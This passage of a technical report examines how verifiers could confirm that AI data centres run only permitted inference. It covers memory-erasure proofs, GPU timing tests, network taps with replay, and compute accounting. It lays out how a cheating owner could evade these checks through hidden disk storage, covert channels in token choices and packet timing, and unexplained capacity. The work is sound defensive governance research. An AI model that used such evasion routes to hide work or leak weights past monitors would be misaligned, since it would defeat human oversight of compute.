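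Perito and Tsudik (2010) avoided the need for tight timing by introducing the *proof of secure erasure*. The verifier doesn't need to know what is in the device's memory, because the device overwrites it. The verifier sends enough random data to fill the memory, and the device returns a short keyed hash of that data. The key is the last part to arrive, so the device can't start calculating the hash early and has to store everything until then. The download protocol in the December 2025 note is similar, except that the device sends all the data back, which doubles the transfer time.

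The verifier still has to know how much memory the device has, and the device must not get help. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) proves that no erasure protocol is secure if a distant helper can take part without restriction, because the device could forward every message to the helper and leave its own memory unerased.

The verifier can prevent this by cutting all of the device's connections, or by setting deadlines too short for a distant helper to meet. Bursuc and colleagues proved that short deadlines can be enough. In their protocols, the device fills its memory and then answers many quick questions about random locations in it. A cheating device that has kept 10 per cent of the memory for itself can answer about 90 per cent of the questions, so its chance of answering 71 in a row correctly is below one in a thousand.

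*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) compared seven protocols on three microcontrollers, with a laptop a metre away as the verifier. On the fastest device, erasing 8 kilobytes took between 1.3 and 29.7 seconds. The quickest protocol guarantees the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. The fastest one from Bursuc and colleagues took 7.2 seconds. The device filled its memory in 0.6 seconds, and nearly all the rest was spent on the verifier's 71 questions, which took about 90 milliseconds each over Bluetooth. A signal can cross an ocean and return in that time, so a real check would need a much faster link to prevent the device from getting help from a distant machine. Gil-Pons and colleagues describe their programs as suitable only for testing performance.

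SAGE (2023) applied software attestation to GPUs, with its clock in a protected area of the server's main processor.

| Scheme | What the device does | Assumption about help | Role of timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWATT | Computes a checksum of known contents | No outside help | A late reply suggests tampering |
| Perito and Tsudik | Stores random data and returns a short hash | No outside help | None |
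| SAGE | Answers checks from the host processor | The host's protected area is honest | The protected area times the GPU |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Fills its memory and returns random pieces | Helpers are too far away to answer in time | Every question has a deadline |

### Filling a GPU server with labels

In 2026 Amodo tried one of the protocols from Bursuc and colleagues on a server with H200 GPUs.

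1. The verifier sends a short seed, which selects a hash function *H*.
2. The prover uses *H* to compute a value, called a label, for each place in its memory. Most labels depend on labels it has already computed.
3. The prover keeps the labels that would take a long time to recompute and overwrites the others as it goes.
4. The verifier asks for the labels at random places. It reports the prover if a reply is wrong or late.

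The label for place *n* is

*L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ))*

where *p₁* to *pₖ* are the places it depends on and ‖ means joining the values end to end. The pattern of dependencies is called a graph.

The choice of graph matters because if each label depended only on the one before it, a cheater could keep every tenth label and rebuild any other with at most nine hashes. The graph from Bursuc and colleagues has enough cross-connections to prevent this. If it fills 65,536 places and a cheater keeps only 60,000 values, at least 5,536 of the required labels would each take at least 65,536 sequential hashes to rebuild.

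The wipe is secure if a cheater can't compute that many hashes before the deadline. Amodo measured 40.9 million hashes a second on the server's CPU and assumed that a question and its answer take one millisecond, so a cheater could compute 40,900 hashes in time. The graph's minimum has to be a power of two, and the first one above 40,900 is 65,536.

Amodo considers one millisecond a safe overestimate, because reading memory takes about 100 nanoseconds and data-centre switches add only microseconds. But a cheater who could compute hashes only 1.6 times as fast could rebuild a missing label before the deadline. Extra processors wouldn't help much, because each hash depends on the result of the previous one, but a chip designed for this hash function might be fast enough.

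The verifier could widen the margin with fairly little extra work by using a larger graph. By Amodo's rule of thumb, the work per stored label grows with the square of the logarithm of the graph's size, so a graph 16 times larger would need about 56 per cent more work per label and would be secure against hashing 25 times as fast. The larger graph would also need more working memory, which the prover can't wipe while using it.

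### Sixty-one hours, then 43 minutes

Amodo first considered a single graph for 130 gibibytes of memory, or about 140 gigabytes. The prover would keep 4.4 billion labels but compute 9.1 trillion, about 2,000 for each one kept. At the measured speed, computing them all would take about 61 hours.

Most of that work is unnecessary, because rebuilding a missing label in such a large graph would take billions of hashes and 65,536 are enough. Amodo therefore split the memory into small chunks, each with its own graph. At 32 bytes per label, a chunk is 2 mebibytes, and the full memory holds about 67,000 of them. By the same rule of thumb, the smaller graphs cut the work roughly fourfold, and the processors can also fill many chunks at once.

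The CPU and the GPU use different hash functions, each chosen to run fast on its own processor. Amodo intends this to stop either one from helping the other to cheat.

These figures rest on different kinds of evidence. The GB200 in the table is a newer Nvidia system that combines CPUs and GPUs, and a compute tray is one of the servers that slide into its rack.

| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
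| CPU hashing speed | 40.9 million a second | Measured |
| Memory wiped on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer | Over 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes, plus its disk | Measured |
| Filling a 1-terabyte disk | About 1 hour 35 minutes | Measured |
| Time for a question and answer | 1 millisecond | Assumed |
| Wiping 130 gibibytes with one graph | 61 hours | Calculated from the hashing speed |
| Wiping a GB200 tray without its disks | 43 minutes | Scaled up from tests on the H200 server |
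| Wiping a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk | Over 24 hours | Scaled up from the one disk |

Amodo has corrected these results once. The original post left out part of the requirement that every stored label be slow to rebuild, so its wipe times were wrong.

The published times cover filling the memory but not the questions afterwards, which should be quick. For a 99.9 per cent chance of catching a cheater who has kept back 1 per cent of the memory, the verifier needs to ask about 690 questions, which take less than a second at one millisecond each. Working out the correct answers takes longer, because the verifier must compute the graph for every chunk it asks about. At Amodo's hashing speed this would take about ten minutes, but the verifier can do it in advance.

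The operating system caused more trouble than the mathematics. A program normally uses *virtual memory*, which the operating system may move to disk, so a program that seems to have filled the memory may not have filled the physical memory. Amodo had to build the wiping program into the core of a stripped-down operating system, and early versions crashed when they overwrote memory the system needed. The program and the drivers have to stay in memory during the wipe, and Amodo hopes to keep this unwiped part below one gibibyte.

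### A tray or a rack?

The 24-hour figure must be for one tray, because the calculation is based on 15 terabytes of disk and the same post puts a rack's memory and disks at about 500 terabytes. Later writers disagree about what the figure covers. Amodo's summary mentions only "a GB200", and at least one commentator has taken that to mean a whole rack.

The difference matters less than it seems, because every tray has its own disks and processors, so a rack also takes about 24 hours if all its trays wipe themselves at once. The trays have to be wiped simultaneously anyway, or a cheater could move data from one to another.

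It matters more for the memory that escapes the wipe. Solid-state disks contain spare storage that the server can't normally reach, but an owner might hide data there by rewriting the disk's internal software. On one reading of Amodo's figures, a rack has more than 100 terabytes of this spare storage, plenty of room for a large model.

### Timing a GPU while it works

A wipe interrupts the GPU's work. Monfared and colleagues looked for ways to test a GPU while it runs other programs. They built four tests:

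- a hash puzzle that the GPU solves by trial and error, using a good deal of memory
- a long series of squarings, each of which needs the previous result
- a puzzle based on multiplying large matrices
- a *residency test*, which checks whether a block of data is still in the GPU's own memory

If a GPU does other work during the puzzles or squarings, its reply is delayed. Monfared and colleagues ran the hash puzzle and the squarings on a T4, a small older GPU, and the matrix puzzle on an H100.

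| Test | Average time alone | With a 2 GB language model running | With a 9 GB language model running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | 19.0 s | 33.3 s | 51.6 s |
| Squarings | 5.1 s | 6.9 s | 9.3 s |
| Matrix puzzle | 2.3 s | 3.0 s | 3.8 s |

The time a GPU takes to solve the hash puzzle depends on luck, so one slow reply is weak evidence that it is running another program. An otherwise idle GPU would take longer than 51.6 seconds about 7 per cent of the time, and the verifier would therefore have to average many puzzles. The squarings take almost the same time on every run, but the delay doesn't reliably indicate how large the other program is. A 12-gigabyte model slowed them less than the 2-gigabyte one did.

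For the residency test, the verifier put 60 gigabytes of random data into an H100 with 96 gigabytes of memory. At unpredictable times, it asked for a hash that the GPU could compute quickly only if the data were still there. When the data were in the server's main memory instead, the reply took over 350 milliseconds longer, which is enough to detect over a network. Running a 48-gigabyte model on the same GPU also caused a visible delay, because the model and the test data didn't both fit in its memory.

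The other 36 gigabytes could be used for anything. A verifier could fill more of the memory, but that would leave less for permitted work. This is the main drawback of the residency test, which hardly slowed the language models or raised power use, whereas the other three tests did both.

Monfared and colleagues suggest detecting help from other machines by using small rounding differences that identify the model of GPU. This would miss help from an identical GPU, which would produce the same differences. They accept this limitation for their purposes, but a verifier at a data centre with thousands of identical GPUs could not.

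The experiments had no formal thresholds, and their results include no rates of false alarms or missed cheating. The language models tested were running inference, so the delays show that a GPU is busy with other work, but not whether that work is training.

### Making a rack forget

A memory wipe erases the results of both training and inference, so it doesn't have to distinguish between them. This is the main reason to use wipes on chips that stay in service. Training is valuable only if its results accumulate, but a rack running inference can reload the permitted model and continue.

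Suppose a rack is secretly training a model with a trillion weights. The weights, plus the running averages that guide their next changes, might take up 10 terabytes, at 10 bytes per weight. After a wipe, the verifier lets the rack reload only the permitted model and the agreed software. A cheater would have to send the weights and averages out before the wipe and bring them back afterwards. Under a bandwidth cap of 10 megabytes a second, that would take nearly 12 days in each direction.

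This would close much of the gap that low-communication training leaves in a bandwidth cap. Such training needs only small, compressed updates because each rack stores what it learned earlier. *Covenant-72B* compressed only 30 steps' worth of changes. Everything a rack has learned over several months would probably be much harder to compress.

Wipes also limit training inside a single rack, which a cap can't do. The 72 H100s could reach the treaty's limit in about five months without wipes, but with a wipe every day they would complete less than 1 per cent of that work before losing their progress.

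A cheater could still keep small changes to the permitted model, because some forms of fine-tuning store what a model has learned in a small add-on file. A one-gigabyte file would pass through the cap in under two minutes, and the cheater could apply it again after every wipe. The cap and the wipes together are therefore better at preventing someone from creating a large new model than at preventing changes to a permitted one.

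### What to do about the disks

A daily wipe of 43 minutes would take up 3 per cent of a rack's time. A 24-hour wipe would leave no time for work, so whether frequent wipes are practical depends on the disks.

The disk in Amodo's test was advertised as writing 4,000 megabytes a second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 gibibytes and averaged about 170 megabytes a second over the full terabyte. Amodo expects newer disks to do better and plans to try writing to several at once. If the 15 terabytes were spread across 15 disks like this one, writing to all of them at once would take the same 95 minutes as writing to one. The CPU might then be unable to produce labels fast enough, in which case the GPUs could help.

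Amodo also wants to investigate wiping only part of a system each time. That would be faster, but the verifier would have to stop a cheater from moving data to a part that is not being wiped.

A simpler remedy is to keep the disks outside the racks. A separate store that the verifier has checked would hold the permitted models and send them to the racks after each wipe. This would cut the time to about 43 minutes and remove the disks' hidden spare storage. But inspectors would have to make sure no disks were left inside the racks.

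Without disks, the verifier might be able to send random data instead of using labels. Amodo decided against this because 500 terabytes would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link, but the 130 gibibytes in its calculation would take about three seconds. The cheater's hashing speed would no longer matter, since nobody can recompute random data. The verifier would need its own server on the site and a fast cable, and would have to disconnect the cable after each wipe so that the owner couldn't use it to get around the cap.

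Cutting the power might be easier still. Ordinary memory loses its contents without electricity, but some data can survive briefly, so the verifier would have to control the switch and wait long enough. The verifier would also have to know that the rack contains no hidden permanent storage. A proof of erasure has the same weakness, because a cheater could fill all the declared memory correctly and keep a secret model on an undeclared disk.

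### Is a wipe necessary if every output is checked?

If the verifier could record everything that leaves a rack and confirm that all of it came from the permitted model, a secretly trained model could not leave the rack. The contents of the rack's memory would then probably not matter.

The usual answer is that the checks won't be perfect, because a verifier will probably test only a sample of the outputs and a cheater might hide information in details such as the timing of messages. Amodo therefore presents wipes as one tool to use alongside network taps, replay and protection against hidden channels.

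How much a wipe adds depends on how fast data can leak. If a cheater could smuggle out 100 kilobytes a second, 1 per cent of the cap used above, copying a one-terabyte model would take about four months. With daily wipes, less than 9 gigabytes would get out before the model was erased from the rack. If the other checks held the leak to one kilobyte a second, copying the same model would take more than 30 years, and wiping the rack would make little difference.

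## How could a check show that only permitted inference was run?

A GPU that is constantly answering memory challenges can't do useful work, and a memory wipe only removes what earlier work left behind. A verifier that wants the owner to keep serving Llama 3.3-70b therefore needs evidence about the GPU while it works. The December 2025 note sketches a way to get this evidence from mathematics alone, but no real machine could run the scheme at a useful speed, so other researchers combine cryptography with monitored cables.

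### Computing on scrambled memory

The scheme again fills 99 per cent of the prover's memory with data from the verifier, but this time the data are the permitted program's working memory, scrambled so that only the verifier can read them.

1. The verifier chooses a secret rule that turns each small block of memory into a random-looking block. Anyone with the key can reverse it.
2. It sends the prover scrambled blocks that stand for an empty memory.
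3. It also sends a program that unscrambles the data, carries out one step of the permitted computation and scrambles the result.
4. The prover runs this program again and again until the computation is finished.
5. The prover returns the contents of its memory, and the verifier checks the result, perhaps with the help of a short proof of correctness.

In symbols, the program in step 3 is

*Obf( x ↦ π(U(π⁻¹(x))) )*

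where *π* is the scrambling rule, *U* is one step of the permitted computation and *Obf* stands for *obfuscation*, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but its code reveals nothing about how. Without obfuscation, the prover could find the key in the program and unscramble everything. If the obfuscation holds, the prover's memory is full of data that it can't read or compress, and the only tool it has for changing them usefully performs the permitted computation. Secret work has to fit into the remaining 1 per cent.

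The author only conjectures that this is secure, and calls the analysis "very non-rigorous, and plausibly false". The analysis assumes an ideal form of obfuscation that cryptographers have proved impossible for programs in general. A weaker form, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, guarantees only that nobody can tell which of two equally long programs with the same behaviour was obfuscated. The author thinks this will probably be enough, but has no proof.

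The scrambling also needs more work. If the same rule turned every empty block into the same string, the prover could store one copy and free the rest of its memory. The prover might also save an old block and restore it later to make the program repeat a step with different data. Mixing fresh random numbers into the blocks might prevent both, and the author expects to need something like this. The sketch doesn't account for disks, so an owner could copy the scrambled memory to disk, train on the GPU and then copy the memory back.

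Even a secure version would be far too slow. Llama 3.3-70b needs about 140 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token. If the obfuscated program performed one operation every millisecond, which is very optimistic, a token would take more than four years on one processor core, or about four hours on 10,000 cores working perfectly together. The author had set a limit of twice the time honest inference takes. A method that handled only matrix multiplications and the simple functions between them might be faster, but the author leaves this as an open problem.

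### Recording everything that crosses the boundary

The mixed designs record everything that enters or leaves a group of machines, and require the owner to explain it afterwards. They don't monitor what happens inside the GPUs, so an owner could still do secret work there, but would struggle to get the results out.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a network tap for the connection between a data centre and the outside world. The tap hashes each group of data packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the prover keeps the data. The verifier can later pick a hash and demand the data behind it, and the prover can't substitute different data.

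The verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes, so the prover might suspect that the processor also sends out secrets. A splitter in the outgoing fibre gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives, and the prover can compute the hashes itself and compare them with that copy. In its simplest form, a splitter is two glass fibres fused together, with no electronics. Inspectors from both sides can examine it, so neither side has to trust the other's chips.

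An owner could try to hide messages in the permitted traffic. To counter this, the tap overwrites spare fields in the packet headers with random numbers, which the two sides generate together so that neither can choose them. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule. Cankaya and colleagues estimate what could still leak from a site with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second.

| How the owner hides data | Possible leak |
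|---|---|
| Choosing between replies that replay would accept | Up to 40 megabits a second |
| Varying the number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | About 2 kilobits a second on a 100-gigabit link, unless the tap fixes the number |
| Breaking off replies at chosen points and blaming faulty hardware | About 1 kilobit a day |

Changing the order of packets could leak much more than changing their number, but the tap can impose a fixed order too. The leak through the replies is harder to stop, because a verifier that tolerates small rounding differences leaves the owner about 0.1 bits of choice in every token. If the owner controls every reply, that is enough across the whole site to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

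The tap is useless if data can go around it. Someone has to guard the building and search for hidden cables and radio transmitters. Even changes in heat or power use could carry data slowly. The design also doesn't limit what an owner can hide in the prompts going in. Taps on the cables inside the site could catch some secret training directly. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya considers taps most practical at the outer boundary, where there is much less traffic, and expects that taps inside the site would have to be installed in phases.

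### Replaying a sample

The recorded traffic becomes evidence when the verifier replays it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sets out the steps.

1. The verifier picks some of the hashes it has received.
2. The prover puts the data behind them into a sealed checking facility on its own site, with a record of the model, software and settings used.
3. A small, simple device confirms that the data match the hashes.
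4. A replay server receives the prompt and computes the reply again. Nobody gives it the original reply, so a compromised server can't just copy it.
5. The small device compares the two replies and reports whether they match.

If the prover can't supply the data, it has failed the check. A reply that doesn't match leads to an investigation.

The replay servers can be much smaller than the site. Suppose they have 1 per cent of its computing power, and each replay costs ten times as much as the original computation because the software has to run on different chips. The verifier can then replay 0.1 per cent of all computations. If *p* is the share it replays and *k* is the number of illicit computations, the chance of replaying at least one of them is

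*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

| Illicit computations | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

Earlier examples used the same formula, with *p* as the share of false records and *k* as the number of replays. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 replays have a 96 per cent chance of catching a prover if 0.1 per cent of its records are false, however many records there are. This takes much less computation at a large site, but it allows more cheating. At a site with a billion requests a day, 0.1 per cent is a million false records. If only 1,000 were false, 3,200 replays would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding one.

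If each illicit computation is the size of an average chat request, about 6,000 tokens including the prompt, then 3,000 of them on a 70-billion-weight model take roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. This is about 1/400,000 of the draft treaty's training limit. But the verifier has to cap the size of each computation. Otherwise the owner could declare a month of training as a single request, and the verifier's sample would probably miss it.

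Replay may also miss a false record if the verifier accepts near matches. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) tested a check that reran steps of AI workflows and accepted a recorded answer if its meaning was close enough to the new ones. When a dishonest recorder gave a confident but wrong answer, the check caught 3 of 29 attempts with one rerun and 2 of 29 with five. More reruns give a more precise measure of how close the answers are, but they don't help if the false answer is close enough to pass.

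### Why the same prompt can give two answers

A verifier that replays inference can't always expect an exact match, because GPUs don't always give the same result twice. They round each number to a fixed length, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

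Inference software chooses the order partly based on the *batch size*, which is the number of requests the GPU is processing together. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers, and occasionally a different word, at busy and quiet times.

One solution is to use *kernels*, the small programs that run on the GPU, that always add numbers in the same order. How much this slows inference is disputed. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, cites a loss of about 20 per cent of throughput for kernels that Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published in 2025. A figure of 5 per cent also circulates for Thinking Machines, but it is for training. The Chinese company DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the kernels of its April 2026 model, V4. These are developers' figures for their own systems, and the slowdown could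 be different in the software that OpenAI or Anthropic uses to serve customers.

Cankaya argues that the prover can keep its ordinary kernels if it records the conditions of each computation. With unmodified inference software on Nvidia GPUs, repeated runs gave identical results, down to the last bit, when these conditions stayed the same:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights
- the way the software divides the model between GPUs
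- the versions of the software
- the batch size at every step

Only the batch size changes constantly, and recording it takes one whole number per step. The exceptions were some kernels for compressed models, in which parallel parts of the program add to the same total in whatever order they finish.

The verifier doesn't need the same GPUs. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates how four types of Nvidia GPU round their results. In one test on parts of a small language model, it reproduced 71 million intermediate values exactly. Replaying 3,200 average requests a day on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would need about three server processors for the arithmetic alone, and probably at least 30 with the extra work of imitating a GPU.

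If this works at scale, it closes most of the 40-megabit leak, because the owner can no longer choose between several acceptable replies. Rounding errors also become evidence of undeclared requests, because adding one to a batch changes the batch size, which usually changes the last digits of the declared replies.

Kernels with a fixed order remove this evidence, because their results don't depend on the batch size. These kernels are the easiest to replay, but they also make undeclared requests the hardest to notice. Even with ordinary kernels, the batch size stopped affecting the results in Cankaya's tests when the GPU was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. A verifier concerned about hidden requests should probably prefer ordinary kernels with recorded batch sizes, and use another check for long prompts.

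The evidence for exact replay is good but narrow. The imitation program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include most of the leading models. Repeated runs of several such models on real GPUs did match, however. The experiments covered only inference on Nvidia chips.

### Whose servers do the replay?

If the replay runs on servers the verifier trusts, the verifier can control exactly which program and weights they use. For Llama 3.3-70b, the verifier loads the public weights and the agreed inference code, then checks whether they reproduce the recorded replies. A reply from any other model will fail this check.

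The check is much harder if the agreement permits inference in general. The verifier then has to read unfamiliar code and decide whether it trains a model. No procedure can do this correctly for every program, so the parties would have to restrict how programs may be written or accept some false alarms. Baker and colleagues also point out that the prover may have made up the declared program to fit the recorded result, because replay shows only that the program gives that result. They suggest extra constraints, such as requiring a declared training history for any model used for large-scale inference, but say it is unclear which constraints would be enough. Permitting only a short list of public models avoids most of these problems.

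The prover worries that the verifier's servers will leak secrets. Physical isolation might hold a hidden leak to about a kilobit a second, which would protect weights well but conversations badly. At that rate, a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years to leak. An average prompt of 5,400 tokens, at two bytes a token, would take only about a minute and a half, and an important algorithmic idea may be no longer than a prompt. In the system overview's design, the prover can limit the risk further by checking everything that leaves the facility, which should normally be just the result of the comparison.

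The replay could instead run on the prover's own servers. The verifier would see only hashes, and the secrets would stay with the prover. But the verifier couldn't read the code or be sure which program the servers ran. It could only limit how much data goes in, how much comes out and how much computing happens in between, because those are all anyone can measure from outside.

### Compartments too small for training

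Can such limits rule out training? Reuter and colleagues (2026) argue that they can in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*. A site's work is *compartmentalized* if its traffic can be divided into pairs of inputs and outputs that meet three conditions:

- each input is smaller than an agreed size
- each output is smaller than an agreed size
- computing the output from the input takes no more than an agreed amount of computing

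The prover first commits to a frozen copy of the model and the inference code. Every output must be reproducible from this copy and one small input. A chat reply easily meets this requirement, because even a million-token conversation is only about 2 megabytes.

Training fails the replay check because its result depends on everything the model has learned so far. If an owner trains on a trillion tokens, a replay server would need all of the training data, about 2 terabytes, and would have to repeat the whole run to reproduce the final model from the frozen copy. That is about a million times the data and computation needed to replay a conversation.

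The owner might try to pass off each training step as a separate small computation. But each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, which aren't in the frozen copy, so the owner would have to include them in the input, along with the running averages that guide training. For a very large model, the weights and averages together take up 10 to 20 terabytes, at least 5 million times the size of the conversation.

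Reuter and colleagues claim that no site could pass their checks during a frontier training run, even with algorithms designed to cheat. This is plausible for training a large model from scratch, because better compression would have to close the gap of six or seven orders of magnitude. The claim is less reassuring for small changes, since a one-gigabyte add-on file from fine-tuning is only 500 times the size of the conversation. The owner could also try to shrink the file further or send it in pieces.

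The checks also don't show by themselves that the frozen copy is on the permitted list. In the split form of reinforcement learning, a hidden site could train a new model, and the owner could freeze that model instead of a permitted one. For Llama, the verifier could compare the committed hash with the public file's hash, but it would still need assurance that the replay server had loaded that file. If owners may change the frozen copy, the agreement has to limit how often they do so.

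Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a commercial design without replay. It divides a site into small pods and limits each pod's traffic to what inference needs. A router also sends every request to a random pod, so the owner can't choose which pod does which part of a training run. This would be quicker to install than taps with replay, and the company, which has a product to sell, offers it as a first phase before them. But the design is a form of bandwidth cap, so it has the same weakness against low-communication training.

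### Proofs instead of replay

The prover could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a reply came from the permitted model without revealing the prompt to the verifier's servers. The taps would still record the traffic, but the prover would supply proofs for a random sample of it instead of handing over the data.

The usual objection is that proofs take too much computation. In one informal experiment with tiny models, proving that a model had produced a certain token took over a million times as long as producing it. Proving every reply would therefore be impractical, but the verifier only needs a sample. If a site spends 0.1 per cent of its computing power on proofs that each take a million times as much computation as the original work, it can prove one token in a billion.

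The 100,000 GPUs in the earlier examples, each generating 500 tokens a second, would then produce about 4,300 proofs a day. An owner who falsified a billion tokens would have a 63 per cent chance of being caught. At two bytes a token, those tokens could carry about 2 gigabytes of hidden data, which would be tolerable in many agreements.

But the calculation leaves out the earlier tokens in the conversation. A model computes each new token from all the tokens before it. During normal inference, the GPU keeps the earlier results in memory and does only the new work, but a proof has to cover the earlier tokens too. If the average conversation is 10,000 tokens long, each proof takes about 10,000 times more compute than the calculation assumed.

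| | One token proved alone | All 10,000 tokens of context included |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens the prover can prove | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 trillion |
| Proofs from 100,000 GPUs | About 4,300 a day | One every 2.3 days |
| Hidden data before a 63% chance of being caught | 2 gigabytes | 20 terabytes |

Twenty terabytes is enough for any current model. So with today's methods, sampling doesn't make the proofs affordable. ("Any current model" would be wrong only for the full training state of the very largest.)

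One proof could cover a whole reply, whose tokens share most of their context. That would recover some of the loss, but GPUs use different kernels for reading text and writing it, and the results differ slightly. The prover would have to make both sets of results match exactly, which would probably slow down inference.

The informal experiment also tried a simplified model that calculated in whole numbers, whose proofs were about ten times faster. But its results differed slightly from the real model's, and that difference left the owner about 0.3 bits of choice in each token, three times as much as tolerant replay does.

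Future proofs may need less computation. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that nothing fundamental prevents such proofs at the largest scale, though they discuss training, not inference. Mistakes in the proof software are another danger. Programmers have sometimes left out a necessary condition, which allowed a prover to prove false statements without anyone noticing.

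### Using up the spare capacity

Replay and proofs both check the work whose results leave the site. To establish directly that no work was left out, the verifier could use what Petrie and colleagues call *compute accounting*. The prover proves how much computing each job took, and the total must equal the site's capacity.

Proving that a chip ran permitted inference doesn't show that it ran nothing else, because inference leaves much of the chip's capacity unused. When a GPU generates a reply, it spends most of its time fetching weights from memory and typically uses less than half of its arithmetic capacity. To rule out other work, the owner would have to fill the rest with useless calculations and prove that it did them.

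The totals would have to match very closely. The table shows how long the unexplained capacity of 100,000 H100s would take to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, on the generous assumption that an owner could use that capacity as efficiently as whole GPUs.

| Capacity accounted for | Unexplained capacity | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60,000 GPUs | 5 hours |
| 95% | 5,000 GPUs | 2.3 days |
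| 99% | 1,000 GPUs | 12 days |
| 99.9% | 100 GPUs | 4 months |

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets the target at 95 per cent, because a cheater may have about 5 per cent of its chips hidden elsewhere anyway. The post's alternative target is replay that leaves less than 0.01 per cent of the traffic open to hidden messages. The 0.1 bits a token in the estimate above is about 0.6 per cent of what a token can carry. That is some 60 times the alternative target's limit, so replay would have to be close to exact. When the post appeared, its author knew of no prototype that reached either target, but later added that both were probably workable.

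Useless work probably cannot fill 99 per cent of a GPU without slowing inference badly, perhaps by more than ten times. The extra calculations must not interfere with the model's memory traffic, and they would run the chip at close to full power. "Full capacity" is also hard to define. As with the energy check, an owner could make room for hidden work by secretly lowering the precision of the declared work, and the verifier would need replay to rule that out.

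Accounting for memory might be easier, because inference already fills much of it with weights and stored conversations. The prover could fill the rest with random data from the verifier, as in the residency test, but this would limit only the size of a secret model.

### How much of this is software?

Only the obfuscation scheme would let a verifier do the check using only questions and answers, and the verifier would still have to know how much memory the prover has. The designs that could run in a real data centre all need equipment or people on site.

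| Design | What software or mathematics does | What people must build, inspect or guard |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated program | Everything during the test | Little beyond the number of machines, their memory and their connections |
| Taps, with replay on trusted servers | Hashing, sampling and comparing replies | Taps, replay servers, cables and the whole building |
| Taps, with replay on the prover's servers | The same, plus limits on data and computing | Taps, the isolation of the replay servers, cables and the building |
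| Taps, with zero-knowledge proofs | Proving each sampled reply | Taps, cables and the building, but no replay servers |
| Using up spare capacity | Proving how much work the chips did | The number and type of the chips, and a way to keep other machines from helping |

The cryptography in the tap designs protects the prover's secrets by reducing what the verifier has to see, but the site still needs guards. Their job is easier than at the shared site in Greenland because they don't have to know what software is on any server, and nobody needs to send a mixed pair of technicians whenever a circuit board fails. They do have to search everyone who leaves, because a technician could carry out a one-terabyte disk in a pocket within minutes, while the worst leak through the replies would take more than two days to send the same amount of data.

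## What would each control cost at one large data centre?

Verification costs money in two ways. The owner loses some or all of the use of its GPUs, and somebody has to pay for guards, technicians and equipment. This section compares these costs at a hypothetical site with 100,000 H100s under an agreement that bans training. The site's 12,500 servers fill 3,125 racks, and the owner expects the chips to last five years.

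### A year without the GPUs

The value of the use lost in a year of shutdown is

*GPUs × utilisation × rental price × 8,760 hours*

If a GPU rents for $3 an hour and customers use it 70 per cent of the time, the loss is $1.84 billion a year. The rent and usage figures are round assumptions, not late-2026 market figures. The loss would be $0.9 billion at $2 an hour and 50 per cent use, and $3.2 billion at $4 an hour and 90 per cent use.

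The owner would save about $70 million a year on electricity if the site draws 100 megawatts on average and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Cankaya values a unit of 256 H100s at about $10 million, or $39,000 per GPU. At a rounded $40,000 per GPU, the site's hardware would cost $4 billion to buy, and the owner's losses would reach that amount in a little over two years.

Rental prices may understate the loss. In Cankaya's example, the same unit produces 50 billion tokens a day, which sell for $2 per million. At that rate, the whole site would earn $14 billion a year. But Cankaya's own estimate of the unit's speed implies only 33 billion tokens a day, and tokens from an old public model might sell for much less than $2 per million.

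### What the cost target allows

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* aims to keep the cost of the added equipment below 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 per cent. Its author expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on this, but acknowledges that it would be sensible to pay far more to avoid a catastrophe. If the target also has to cover staff and lost output over five years, the site can spend $80 million a year at 10 per cent, or $8 million at 1 per cent.

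The looser limit equals 4.3 per cent of the site's yearly output, so a control that slows inference by 5 per cent exceeds it even without equipment costs. Under the stricter limit, the site could employ 32 people at an assumed $250,000 a year each. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes about five people, so the whole budget would cover six posts.

According to Rodriguez and Cox, *Plan A* projects that the first verification hardware will cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. The added cost here would be $4 million to $40 million, plus staff costs.

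### Three ways to keep the site running

The table gives rough yearly costs, with equipment costs spread over five years. It assumes that the verifier adds 20 guard posts whichever control it uses.

| Yearly cost, in millions of dollars | Trusted set-up | Bandwidth cap and sensors | Taps and sampled replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 1 | 8 | 21 |
| Verifier's guards | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Technicians and investigators | 24 | 5 | 5 |
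| Hardware destroyed in inspections | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| Servers out of use during updates | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 53 | 38 | 64 |
| Five-year total as a share of hardware cost | 7% | 5% | 8% |

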